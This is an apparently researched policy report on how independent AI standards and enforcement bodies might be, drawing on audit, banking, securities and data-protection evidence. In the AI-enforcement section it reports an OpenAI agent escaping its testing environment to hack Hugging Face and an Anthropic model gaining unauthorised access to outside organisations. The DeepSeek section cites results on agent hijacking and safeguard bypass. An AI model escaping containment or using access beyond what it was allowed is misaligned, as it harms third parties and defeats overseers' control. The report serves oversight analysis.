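Demis Hassabis published his plan for an American-led standards body on 14 July 2026. Companies would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required to release a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the body was also meant to slow the industry if necessary.

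Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but it did not win enough support within the administration, according to Stan, citing The Information. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), also citing The Information, attributes the failure to public opposition from chief executives Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

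OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, The Straits Times reported. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release;
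- setting rules for how companies report safety and security incidents;
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority would also test models itself. Some members thought the US government's testing centre lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted the authority to supplement its work, but nobody had settled how to divide the testing.

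People discussed as possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had already approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US centre. According to 李, the working group had not yet contacted some of the people on its list.

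### What industry money could buy

The planned authority's main advantage is that the companies can create it quickly, by contract, without a new law or executive order. The companies also have many of the people who know how to test advanced models. Nguyen and colleagues are wary of industry control but think industry could fund and staff most of what is missing.

Money would help too. If the three founders each paid a hypothetical $20 million a year, the authority would have six times the budget of the US centre.

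A private authority would also be more independent of the White House, which in 2026 halted the US centre's public reports and reportedly had its director removed. Officials could not do either of these things at a private body with no legal powers. If Congress gave the body legal powers, the Constitution would probably require some presidential control over it.

That distance would protect the authority better from direct orders than from informal requests. The White House could still pressure the founders, as it reportedly did with OpenAI and Anthropic over British testing. It also encouraged the three companies to write standards first, and a recent White House adviser is a candidate to lead the authority.

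### What FINRA has that the authority would lack

FINRA has to ask the SEC before it can give industry a majority on its board, and anyone who objects can send the SEC comments. The planned authority would have no such overseer, so its founders could change its board without asking any public body.

FINRA's members also can't easily leave, while a company that disliked the authority's findings could resign. If the three founders paid equal shares, one departure would remove a third of the budget. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing one hardly affects its income. Binding contracts could make leaving the authority harder, but the reported plans contain no information on whether the founders would sign them.

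The founders would also help decide which competitors the rules covered, because the authority would define which models are advanced enough to need assessment. Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but the authority's standards might apply to them later. Critics worry that those standards could keep competitors out of the market. A strict rule might be justified on safety grounds and still help the founders, so outsiders would need to see the reasons for it.

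Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to resist treating an American industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. They also expect the public to distrust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protecting funding for work on subjects such as privacy. This would let a wider range of people object to a decision, but it would not stop companies from choosing lenient testers.

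### Remedies compared with the Gujarat reform

The authority's plan to certify auditors resembles a safeguard that failed in Gujarat. Auditors there needed technical qualifications and could lose their certificates for lying, yet many of their readings were false. Certification can keep out incompetent testers, but it doesn't stop competent ones from trying to please the company that hires them. Other proposals would change more of the relationship between companies and testers.

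| Remedy | Can a company choose its tester? | Can a company control the tester's pay? | Does someone repeat the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified auditors alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate standards, infrastructure and evaluation | Not specified | Not specified for evaluators | Not specified |
| Federal clearinghouse | No | Much less, because fees go through the clearinghouse | Not among its main recommendations |
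| Multi-year funding tied to access | Possibly, when it signs | Less, until the agreement ends | Not specified |

Nguyen and colleagues want to separate three functions. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that builds AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. Examples are the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group.

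The Gujarat experiment provides little evidence on who should pay for standards, because the legal pollution limits were the same for both groups of factories. Keeping industry money out of standard-setting still makes sense, since a dangerous model can pass an honest test if the standard is weak. But the experiment suggests that choosing public-spirited evaluators is not enough, because the same audit firms behaved differently when their incentives changed. The proposal would be stronger if it also specified who assigns an evaluator to each model and who pays them.

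The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. It recommends a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. A company could no longer reward a lenient auditor with its next contract. Unlike the planned standards authority, the clearinghouse would also put the auditors under government oversight.

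The clearinghouse's main weakness is that companies would have to opt in. In Gujarat the regulator could close a factory that failed to submit an audit, and about 30 per cent of the factories in the study still didn't submit one each year. An AI company that expects a bad result would have even less reason to join a voluntary scheme. Congress could make participation compulsory, or large customers could refuse to buy models that had not gone through the clearinghouse.

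Random assignment would also be harder with AI companies than with factories. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Some of these organisations' staff may also hope to work for the companies they test. Testers also need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need such time, so a clearinghouse might assign a tester to one company for three years and then move it to another.

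Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a simpler option, an independently managed fund that pays outside testers. The fund would approve testers' methods and set minimum requirements for them, such as experience in attacking models to find weaknesses. Separate management could also reduce the antitrust risk when competing companies pool their money. According to the plan, funding alone is not enough. If companies could still pick their testers, the testers would still have a reason to be lenient, as Duflo and colleagues expected of central payment without random assignment.

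Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that tie funding to model access. These resemble the Gujarat rule that a factory could not dismiss its auditor. The protection would weaken as renewal approached, unless someone other than the company decided on renewal.

Reforms like these may be politically difficult. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor. When Congress reformed American company audits in 2002, three former SEC chairs supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

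None of the AI proposals clearly includes the repeat tests that helped keep the Gujarat auditors honest. Repeat tests would be harder to arrange for AI, because companies keep changing their models and, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, there is no settled science for assessing them. A second team could still run the same tests on the same version of a model. This would expose invented or missing results, but not badly chosen tests. If private auditors assessed 30 models a year, a public institute could match the Gujarat rate by retesting six.

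## Whether independence changes enforcement

The Gujarat audits suggest that an honest finding changes little if nobody acts on it. Lawmakers make regulators independent partly to get them to act against powerful companies. The best evidence on whether this works comes from American bank and securities regulators and from Europe's data protection authorities. The AI enforcers have a record of only a few months.

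### Where a case can fail

Enforcement usually takes five steps, and politicians or companies can apply pressure at each of them.

| Step | What the regulator does | Pressure from politicians | Pressure from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Looks for violations and receives complaints | They cut the budget for inspections | They report incidents late or vaguely |
| Investigate | Demands documents and questions staff | They ask why the agency is troubling a local employer | They contest each demand |
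| Decide | Brings a case or closes the file | They appoint leaders who dislike such cases | They lobby, or hint at jobs |
| Sanction | Sets a fine or orders a change | They ask for leniency to protect jobs | They threaten to move elsewhere |
| Defend in court | Answers the company's appeal | New leaders drop the case | They outspend the agency |

Pressure at the last step is the easiest to see because courts keep public records. In 2025 President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, whom a jury had convicted of fraud. The pardon did not cover a separate civil case by the SEC. But Bloomberg Law's *SEC Enforcers Ease Up on Fraudsters After Trump Criminal Pardons* reports that, according to Milton's spokesperson, the SEC had told the defence it planned to dismiss that case too.

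### Why counting fines misleads

Suppose one regulator punishes 10 of the 20 violations in its industry, and another punishes 10 of 100. Both impose ten fines, but a violation is five times as likely to be punished under the first. Researchers can rarely correct for this, since nobody knows how many violations went undetected.

Official totals have other faults. The SEC's statistics count some actions more than once and assign actions to the place where a company has its headquarters, as Berenberg-Gossler and Pina point out in *Gubernatorial Elections Decrease State-level Regulatory Actions of Investment Advisers*. Totals also often fall when a new president takes office, according to the law-firm paper *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure*, which adds that the administration that took office in 2025 seems to be concentrating on deliberate misconduct and bringing fewer cases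 over negligence. A lower count under a new president could reflect political pressure or a different view of what deserves punishment.

More reliable studies compare two regulators that deal with the same company, or one regulator at times when the political pressure on it differs.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

American banks with a state licence have a state supervisor and a federal one. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings the two supervisors gave the same bank in examinations from 1996 to 2010.

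The rotation makes the comparison fair. Banks can choose their supervisors by changing their licence, so a lenient supervisor might attract a different kind of bank. Here, supervisors rotated on a fixed timetable, regardless of the bank's condition.

Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. They made 62 per cent of the downgrades, and state examiners made the rest. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

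Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns than under the other supervisor, but their lending grew at the same rate. Some figures began to change in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. If banks were preparing for stricter examinations, the real difference in strictness is larger than the measured one.

State leniency seems to have done harm. A bank whose federal ratings had been unusually harsh compared with its state ratings (by one standard deviation) was about 40 per cent more likely to get into severe difficulty later. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because lenient supervisors were not assigned to banks or states at random.

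Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the cause of the leniency and found that the local economy mattered most. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between the two supervisors was about 50 per cent wider, even though weak banks probably need a strict examiner most at such times. State supervisors apparently wanted to protect local jobs and lending. They were also more lenient in states that spent less on training examiners or had fewer experienced ones. The researchers found no evidence that corruption or the revolving door explained the leniency. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were tougher, much like the SEC lawyers who left for specialist law firms.

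The study is strong evidence that enforcement depends on who supervises, but it does not isolate the effect of independence. Federal supervisors are further from local politics than state supervisors, but they differ in other ways too. For instance, states charge banks fees that rise with size, while the two federal agencies in the study charge nothing for examinations. State examiners were especially lenient with large banks, possibly because those banks pay more, employ more people, can leave more easily or are harder to understand. The study also did not compare supervisors with strong and weak protection from dismissal. It covered mostly small, healthy banks, because a bank left the rotation if its rating became worse than 2.

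Before the rotation, both supervisors examined these banks together every time. After the supervisors began to alternate, the banks' ratings became more lenient than those of similar banks outside the scheme. Alternating saved money but weakened the tougher supervisor's control, which matters for any regulator that shares its work.

### Elections, Congress and securities cases

Berenberg-Gossler and Pina come closer to testing independence from politicians. In the United States, state, federal and self-regulatory bodies all police investment advisers. Governors commonly appoint the state regulators but don't directly control the other two. The researchers collected 9,750 regulatory actions from 1990 to 2019 and compared states that were about to elect a governor with states that were not.

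State regulators took fewer actions starting about four months before an election. Federal and self-regulatory bodies did not slow down in the same states, and elections to the US Senate had no effect on any of the three groups. The most likely explanation is therefore that state regulators face pressure through the governor.

The slowdown was modest, at most about 13 per cent of the normal month-to-month variation, and the estimates for individual months are imprecise. The self-regulatory bodies' steady record does not prove that they were strict, because their members could press for leniency all year.

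Federal regulators face pressure from Congress. Mehta and Zhao (2020), in *Politician careers and SEC enforcement against financial misconduct*, studied members of the congressional committees that oversee the SEC. These politicians were 31 per cent more likely to lose re-election after the SEC acted against a company in their area, which gives them a reason to interfere. The SEC seemed to time its announcements of such actions around their elections. Companies in their districts were less likely to face SEC action, and paid smaller penalties when they did.

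*Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) similarly found that companies with long-standing ties to politicians through donations and lobbying faced fewer SEC actions and lower penalties than other companies. The advantage was largest for companies that donated to politicians well placed to pressure the SEC.

Lawyers generally assumed at the time that a president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. That assumption gave the agency some independence from the president, but none from Congress, which sets its budget and can summon its chair. The two studies are consistent with Chief Justice Roberts's suspicion that officials with this protection become more deferential to Congress. Because the studies cover only one agency, they do not show that officials without the protection would resist Congress better.

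Other research weakens the argument that the SEC is simply captured. The SEC also reviews companies' financial reports and sends them letters about possible faults. *Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) found that politically connected companies were more likely to receive these reviews, and that their reviews covered more issues and involved more senior staff. Both sets of results could be right. Staff may examine connected companies closely, but pressure may then affect the agency's decision on whether to bring a case. Or the reviews may lead those companies to correct their accounts before they break the law, so they would deserve fewer penalties.

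*Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) argues that politicians may also be acting for voters, who might lose their jobs if a large employer is punished. This changes how one should judge the politicians' motives, but a company in a powerful district would still get better treatment than its competitors elsewhere.

Some of the bias may come from inside the agency, and protecting commissioners from outside orders would not stop that part. Simon Business School's *Partisan regulatory actions* describes research finding that the SEC put excessive resources into investigating companies whose politics differed from its leaders'. Lawyers in offices that brought more of these partisan cases were more likely to be promoted.

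Giving investigators more autonomy within an agency may improve enforcement. In 2007 the SEC promoted six district offices that had reported to regional ones. The promoted offices gained autonomy, staff and larger budgets, and they opened more cases, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* (2026). Companies in their areas also manipulated their reported earnings less. Because the offices gained autonomy and money together, we can't tell how much the autonomy alone would have achieved.

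### Ireland under Europe's strict standard

EU law requires every national data protection authority to act with complete independence, and the Court of Justice has applied that rule strictly. The authorities still have different enforcement records, so the rule alone does not determine enforcement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, almost four times as much as the French authority in second place, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer*. It also imposed eight of the ten largest fines.

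Ireland's critics nevertheless regard it as one of Europe's softer enforcers. Location explains much of this apparent contradiction. Many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and EU rules normally put the authority where a company has its main base in charge of its cross-border cases. Ireland therefore gets most of the cases that could lead to enormous fines.

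Ireland's fine totals also depend on very few decisions. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that Ireland imposed €530.77 million in fines in 2025. Almost all of that was a single €530 million fine against TikTok for transferring users' data to China, which TikTok is appealing. Irish Legal News' *Data Protection Commission imposed €652m in fines last year* (2025) reports that the authority completed 11 inquiries and imposed €652 million in fines in 2024, 87 per cent of it on LinkedIn and Meta.

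Disagreements between Ireland and other authorities are more informative. The lead authority must show the others a draft of its decision. If they object and the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. The Board pushed Ireland towards much larger fines in several cases.

| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
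|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, what it told users about their data (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for personalised advertising (January 2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers of data to the United States (May 2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

As in the American bank study, two sets of officials judged the same company, but this comparison is less fair because only cases that provoke an objection reach the Board. Ireland also has to defend the final decision in court, so the other authorities risk little by asking for a larger fine.

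Critics also complained about delays. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98 per cent of the major EU cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. That year the European Parliament asked the Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the law properly. The Irish authority answered such criticism by saying that its cases were complex and its decisions had to survive an appeal.

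In 2023 the Irish authority also objected when the Board told it to investigate Facebook and Instagram further. It argued that the Board had no general power to direct an independent national authority. The EU's General Court rejected its challenge in January 2025. The Irish authority had used its independence to resist an instruction to investigate more, which is not what most advocates of independence intend.

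Staff shortages could explain some of the delay. The authority had 295 employees in 2025 (McGinley, Brennan and colleagues, 2026, *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025*). It received 16,160 new cases that year, 45 per cent more than in 2024 and about 55 per employee. It closed 11,734, so it ended the year with over 4,400 more open cases than it started with. Many complainants now use AI tools to write to the authority, which may be adding to its workload.

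Procedure also slows cases, because the other authorities have to review each draft in a large cross-border case and an Irish court has to confirm a fine before the authority can collect it. But neither procedure nor staffing easily explains why Ireland's drafts proposed such low fines, since its officials had already finished those investigations. They may have read the law differently, worried about losing in court or wanted to avoid harming large employers. The last motive would match what Agarwal and colleagues found among state bank supervisors, but there is no comparable study of Ireland.

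The Irish case is good evidence that a strict legal standard of independence does not produce uniform enforcement. We can learn little from it about whether the standard helps, because nobody can observe how the same authority would have treated the same companies if it had answered to a minister.

### What AI enforcers have done so far

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties began. EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but kept this date, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

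The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Makers of the models that pose the greatest risks had to answer extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it detect violations that companies do not report.

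The AI Office faced an early test in the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent requests to both. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. In September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined a company or restricted a model under these powers.

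Politicians have sometimes pressed the office to be stricter. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post, and urged the office to use its powers more actively. An office fully protected from politicians could ignore this kind of pressure as well as pressure to be lenient.

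The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The FTC started the investigation earlier in 2026, the same year the Supreme Court allowed the president to dismiss its commissioners at will. News of the investigation came a day after technology leaders signed the voluntary accord at the White House, as reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

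In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic 50-page demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October, the day Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Curi (2026) writes in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning to investors that the government would probably keep singling it out.

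The evidence for that reading is mixed. OpenAI received the same kind of demand for documents, people at other AI companies have also had to testify or prepare to, and both companies had real incidents to explain. No published evidence shows that the White House chose the targets. But the suspicion is understandable, because the White House had reportedly removed a director of the US testing centre over past work at Anthropic.

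Presidential control has not stopped the FTC from investigating the country's leading AI companies. The greater danger may be selective enforcement. If an agency pursued only companies that the president disliked, every case might be well founded and the number of cases might rise. Companies would still learn that pleasing the president protects them better than making their models safe.

The president does not control state enforcers, but they have political ties of their own. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027, so the state has not yet been able to enforce it. The act allows penalties of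 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small compared with EU fines, which could reach €1.2 billion for a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion.

Voters elect the attorney general in both states. An elected enforcer doesn't need the governor's permission to sue an AI company, but has to raise campaign money and think about local jobs. California is home to several of the largest AI developers, so its attorney general could face the same conflict as a state bank supervisor in a recession. The attorney general might just as well win votes by taking on an unpopular company.

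This record is too short to tell whether independence affects AI enforcement. The European powers are four months old, and the American investigation is unfinished. The enforcers also apply different laws. The AI Office and the FTC are both questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which may allow a useful comparison. If both reach decisions, researchers could compare how two enforcers that answer to different political authorities treated the same companies, but they would still have to separate the effect of political control from the effect of the laws.

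## Whether independence brings trust and better results

An independent regulator can be useful even if it rarely fines anyone. Companies may invest more because they expect fair treatment, and other governments may accept its findings without repeating the work. The best evidence comes from European telephone companies, utilities and competition authorities. For AI bodies, the most useful case is the US centre's testing of Chinese models.

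### Telephone charges where the state owns a competitor

When European countries opened their telephone markets in the 1990s, new companies had to pay the former monopoly to deliver calls to its customers. Regulators supervised this charge, but many governments still owned all or part of the former monopoly and so gained if the charge was high. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) tested whether more independent regulators kept the charge down.

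Researchers compared charges for local calls in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003. They also scored each country's regulator on 12 features, including whether its members had fixed terms, where its money came from and whether it shared its powers with a ministry. The average score was about 6.5 out of 12, and the average charge was 1.07 eurocents a minute.

State-owned companies enjoyed higher charges than private ones, but the gap was smaller where the regulator scored higher. In Edwards and Waverman's preferred estimate, the gap between a fully state-owned company and a fully private one was:

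*extra charge (eurocents a minute) = 2.618 − 0.344 × independence score*

At a score of 6.5, the extra charge is 0.38 eurocents, more than a third of the average charge. One more protective feature would almost eliminate the extra charge. Where the company was fully private, the regulator's score made no clear difference.

Governments chose these features, which complicates the comparison. A country whose ministers tend to interfere may write stronger rules to reassure investors, and this would make the rules look less useful than they are. Britain scored only 5.75, although most experts regarded its telephone regulator as the EU's benchmark for independence. Edwards and Waverman tried to correct for this by sorting the scores into three groups and using the group to predict each score. This correction is weak because the same government choices determine both the group and the score. Their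 comparison of each country with itself over time is more convincing, and in it one extra feature was associated with a charge 0.22 eurocents lower.

The index also counts whether the regulator had enough staff, money and experience, so some of the effect may come from competence.

### Investment by utilities

In *Independent Agencies, Political Interference and Firm Investment*, Cambini and Rondi (2017) asked whether utilities invest more under an independent regulator than under a ministry. They followed 80 publicly traded energy, telephone, water and transport companies from the same 15 countries between 1994 and 2004. Some of the companies came under an independent regulator during those years.

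Companies in industries that gained an independent regulator raised their yearly investment by 2.4 to 3.3 per cent of their capital stock, in the estimates that best allow for past investment. Average yearly investment was about 11 per cent of capital stock, so a company with €1 billion of capital would invest roughly €24–33 million more a year, on top of about €110 million. The increase was largest among telephone companies.

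A government might create a regulator because its networks need investment, so Cambini and Rondi had to separate the regulator's effect from the government's reasons for creating it. They found no sign that investment was already rising in the three years before a government created a regulator. They then predicted where regulators would appear from each country's political features, such as the rule of law and government stability, and used those predictions in place of the governments' actual choices.

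This second method works only if those features affect investment solely through the regulator. Cambini and Rondi found no direct link between those features and investment, even in years without a regulator. But their sample is small, so they could have missed a modest link, and investors probably value the rule of law apart from its effect on the regulator. The direction of their result is therefore more reliable than its size.

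The benefit also shrank as governments moved to the right. Under a government of average political orientation, it was only about half a percentage point, and under the most right-wing governments it disappeared or turned negative. Cambini and Rondi attribute this to political interference, arguing that governments that want less regulation may clash with the regulator and make its rules less predictable. But they measured the governing parties' ideology, not what ministers did to regulators, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

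### The quality of decisions

Higher investment doesn't prove that a regulator is doing good work, since a regulator could attract investors by letting companies overcharge. Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, therefore studied how well competition authorities did their work. They used ratings from the Global Competition Review, a trade publication that gives authorities one to five stars each year. Its editors conduct interviews, look at data on budgets, staff and cases, and survey lawyers, economists and others who have dealt with an authority.

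The study covers 30 mostly rich countries from 2005 to 2014. Koop and Hanretty scored each authority's legal independence and, separately, its accountability, meaning how far the law lets politicians require it to report on and explain its conduct. They measured accountability mainly by whether the authority had to send plans, budgets and reports to the government or parliament. The two scores were almost unrelated, so legal independence did not require low accountability.

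An authority that was average in every respect had a 20 per cent chance of earning four stars or more. Raising its independence from the average to the top fifth increased that chance to just over 40 per cent. The same increase in accountability lowered the chance from 20 to about 12 per cent, although this result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Koop and Hanretty had expected accountability to make independence work better but found no clear evidence that it did.

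Routine reports may take time away from cases. Authorities may also soften their decisions because they know politicians will question them later. Koop and Hanretty defend accountability on democratic grounds, even if it has drawbacks. Their finding is about general paperwork and is weak evidence about more specific checks, such as a legislative committee that compares an AI institute's public ratings with its classified results.

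The expert ratings have several weaknesses:

- Only about one in seven of the experts whom the publication identified answered its survey.
- Most respondents were lawyers and economists, who may value different things from consumers.
- The ratings barely changed from year to year, which could reflect consistent judgment or old reputations.
- The publication gives credit for pursuing politically sensitive cases, so it partly counts independence as quality.

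The last weakness is the most serious, because it could produce a link between independence and quality even if independent authorities analysed cases no better than other authorities. The ratings do have some connection to results, since they correlate moderately, at about 0.4, with business executives' views of how effective competition policy is.

Some authorities also departed from the pattern. Germany's had one of the lower scores for legal independence but reached five stars, while Mexico's had the highest score after 2013 but only three stars. Koop and Hanretty allowed for differences in staff, powers and general government effectiveness, but they could not separate the effect of independence from governments' reasons for granting it.

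### What the public trusts and what it accepts

Polls suggest the public does not want to leave AI safety to companies. In a 2023 survey of about 4,000 people in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the most common answer, chosen by 41 per cent, was that an independent regulator should be responsible for the safe use of AI. In a follow-up survey in late 2024, more than 75 per cent said it was important for the government or independent regulators, not just companies, to oversee AI safety. That question grouped the government with independent regulators, so it can't show whether people want regulators to be independent of ministers.

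People can trust a body without accepting its decisions. A shop owner might believe a report that an AI tool is unsafe and still oppose a ban because the tool saves money. A company that distrusts a regulator might still obey it to avoid a fine.

The psychologist Tom Tyler's interviews with Chicago residents, published in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), suggest that people more readily accept an unwelcome decision from the police or a court if they think the process was fair. But in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found in many experiments that people cared much more about getting the outcome they wanted than about whether the process was fair. If that also applies to AI, independence may persuade more people to believe a test result without making many more of them accept a ban they dislike.

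Neither work tested the effect of a regulator's independence. An experiment could show people the same verdict on an AI model and vary only whether it came from a ministry, an independent body or an industry-funded one. Researchers could then ask whether people believed the verdict and, separately, whether they would accept a decision based on it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI safety bodies.

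### Earning belief through a record

People may also trust a public body because of its record, even if the law gives it little protection. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, compares US government departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials in the Post Office and the Agriculture Department won programmes that politicians had not planned to give them. They belonged to ordinary departments under the president, but they were known for doing things that nobody else could do, and they had supporters in both parties and in many parts of society. Politicians therefore risked political damage if they overruled them. The Interior Department had no comparable reputation and gained much less freedom.

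Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) applies the same idea to the FDA, which approves new medicines. He divides an agency's reputation into four parts: whether it gets results, has technical skill, behaves ethically and follows proper procedures. An AI institute could be strong in one part and weak in another. For example, companies might admire its technical skill while the public doubted that it would report those companies' failures.

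The FDA's most famous success came in 1960 and 1961, when reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. In 1962 Congress gave the agency stronger powers over new drugs. The FDA still belongs to a government department, and the president can dismiss its head.

An AI institute could build a record in a similar way, for instance by finding a dangerous flaw that the company confirms and repairs. But if the institute can't publish its findings, it may impress companies and security agencies without earning the wider public's trust. Concern for reputation can also make officials too cautious. They may fear approving one dangerous product more than delaying ten useful ones, because the public is more likely to notice a dangerous approval than a delay.

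### Whether governments believe one another's tests

Governments do not yet seem willing to rely on one another's model tests. NIST lists a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, and an international network of testing bodies has published practices and open questions on how to measure AI systems. Neither form of cooperation commits a country to accept another's results. After the White House interrupted British testing in September 2026, the British institute resumed its own testing, which suggests that Britain does not consider American tests a substitute.

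Foreign governments have the most reason to doubt a public body when it tests its own country's competitors. The US centre has repeatedly tested Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the centre's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The centre used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), including some that were public and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

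| Finding | Why a foreign government might want to check it |
|---|---|
| The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Outsiders can't repeat the private benchmarks |
| One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance | The figure is for one of the four American models |
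| Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions | The attacks took place in a simulation |
| The same model answered 94 per cent of malicious requests after a common trick to bypass its safeguards, against 8 per cent for American models | Other tricks might give a different gap |
| DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Someone had to decide which statements were misleading |

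The gap in the fourth row is large enough that a small change in method would probably not remove it. The last row depends most on political judgment. The centre looked for the Chinese government's narratives but, as far as the summary shows, not for the American government's, and a fair test of political bias would look for both.

A foreign official who read only the statement on the results by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would have good reason to suspect the tests. Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre was far more careful in its own report. According to MeriTalk, it warned that its measurements had known limitations and that including a model did not mean that the model was better than any other.

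In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare. Hartford has a stake in the argument as a developer of open AI models, but is right that NIST's report contains no evidence of malicious code, hidden backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. This does not refute the centre's main security findings, which were about how easily an outsider could misuse or hijack the models, a risk that exists whatever the developer intended. The centre's disclaimers address some of the criticism of its methods but not the complaint about political framing.

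Later reports were more measured. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable from a Chinese company when it came out in November 2025, but was still behind the leading American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier in 2026. The centre used nine benchmarks, two of which it kept private, and found the model cheaper to use on five of the seven where it compared costs. Publishing a result that favoured a Chinese company is some evidence of the centre's honesty.

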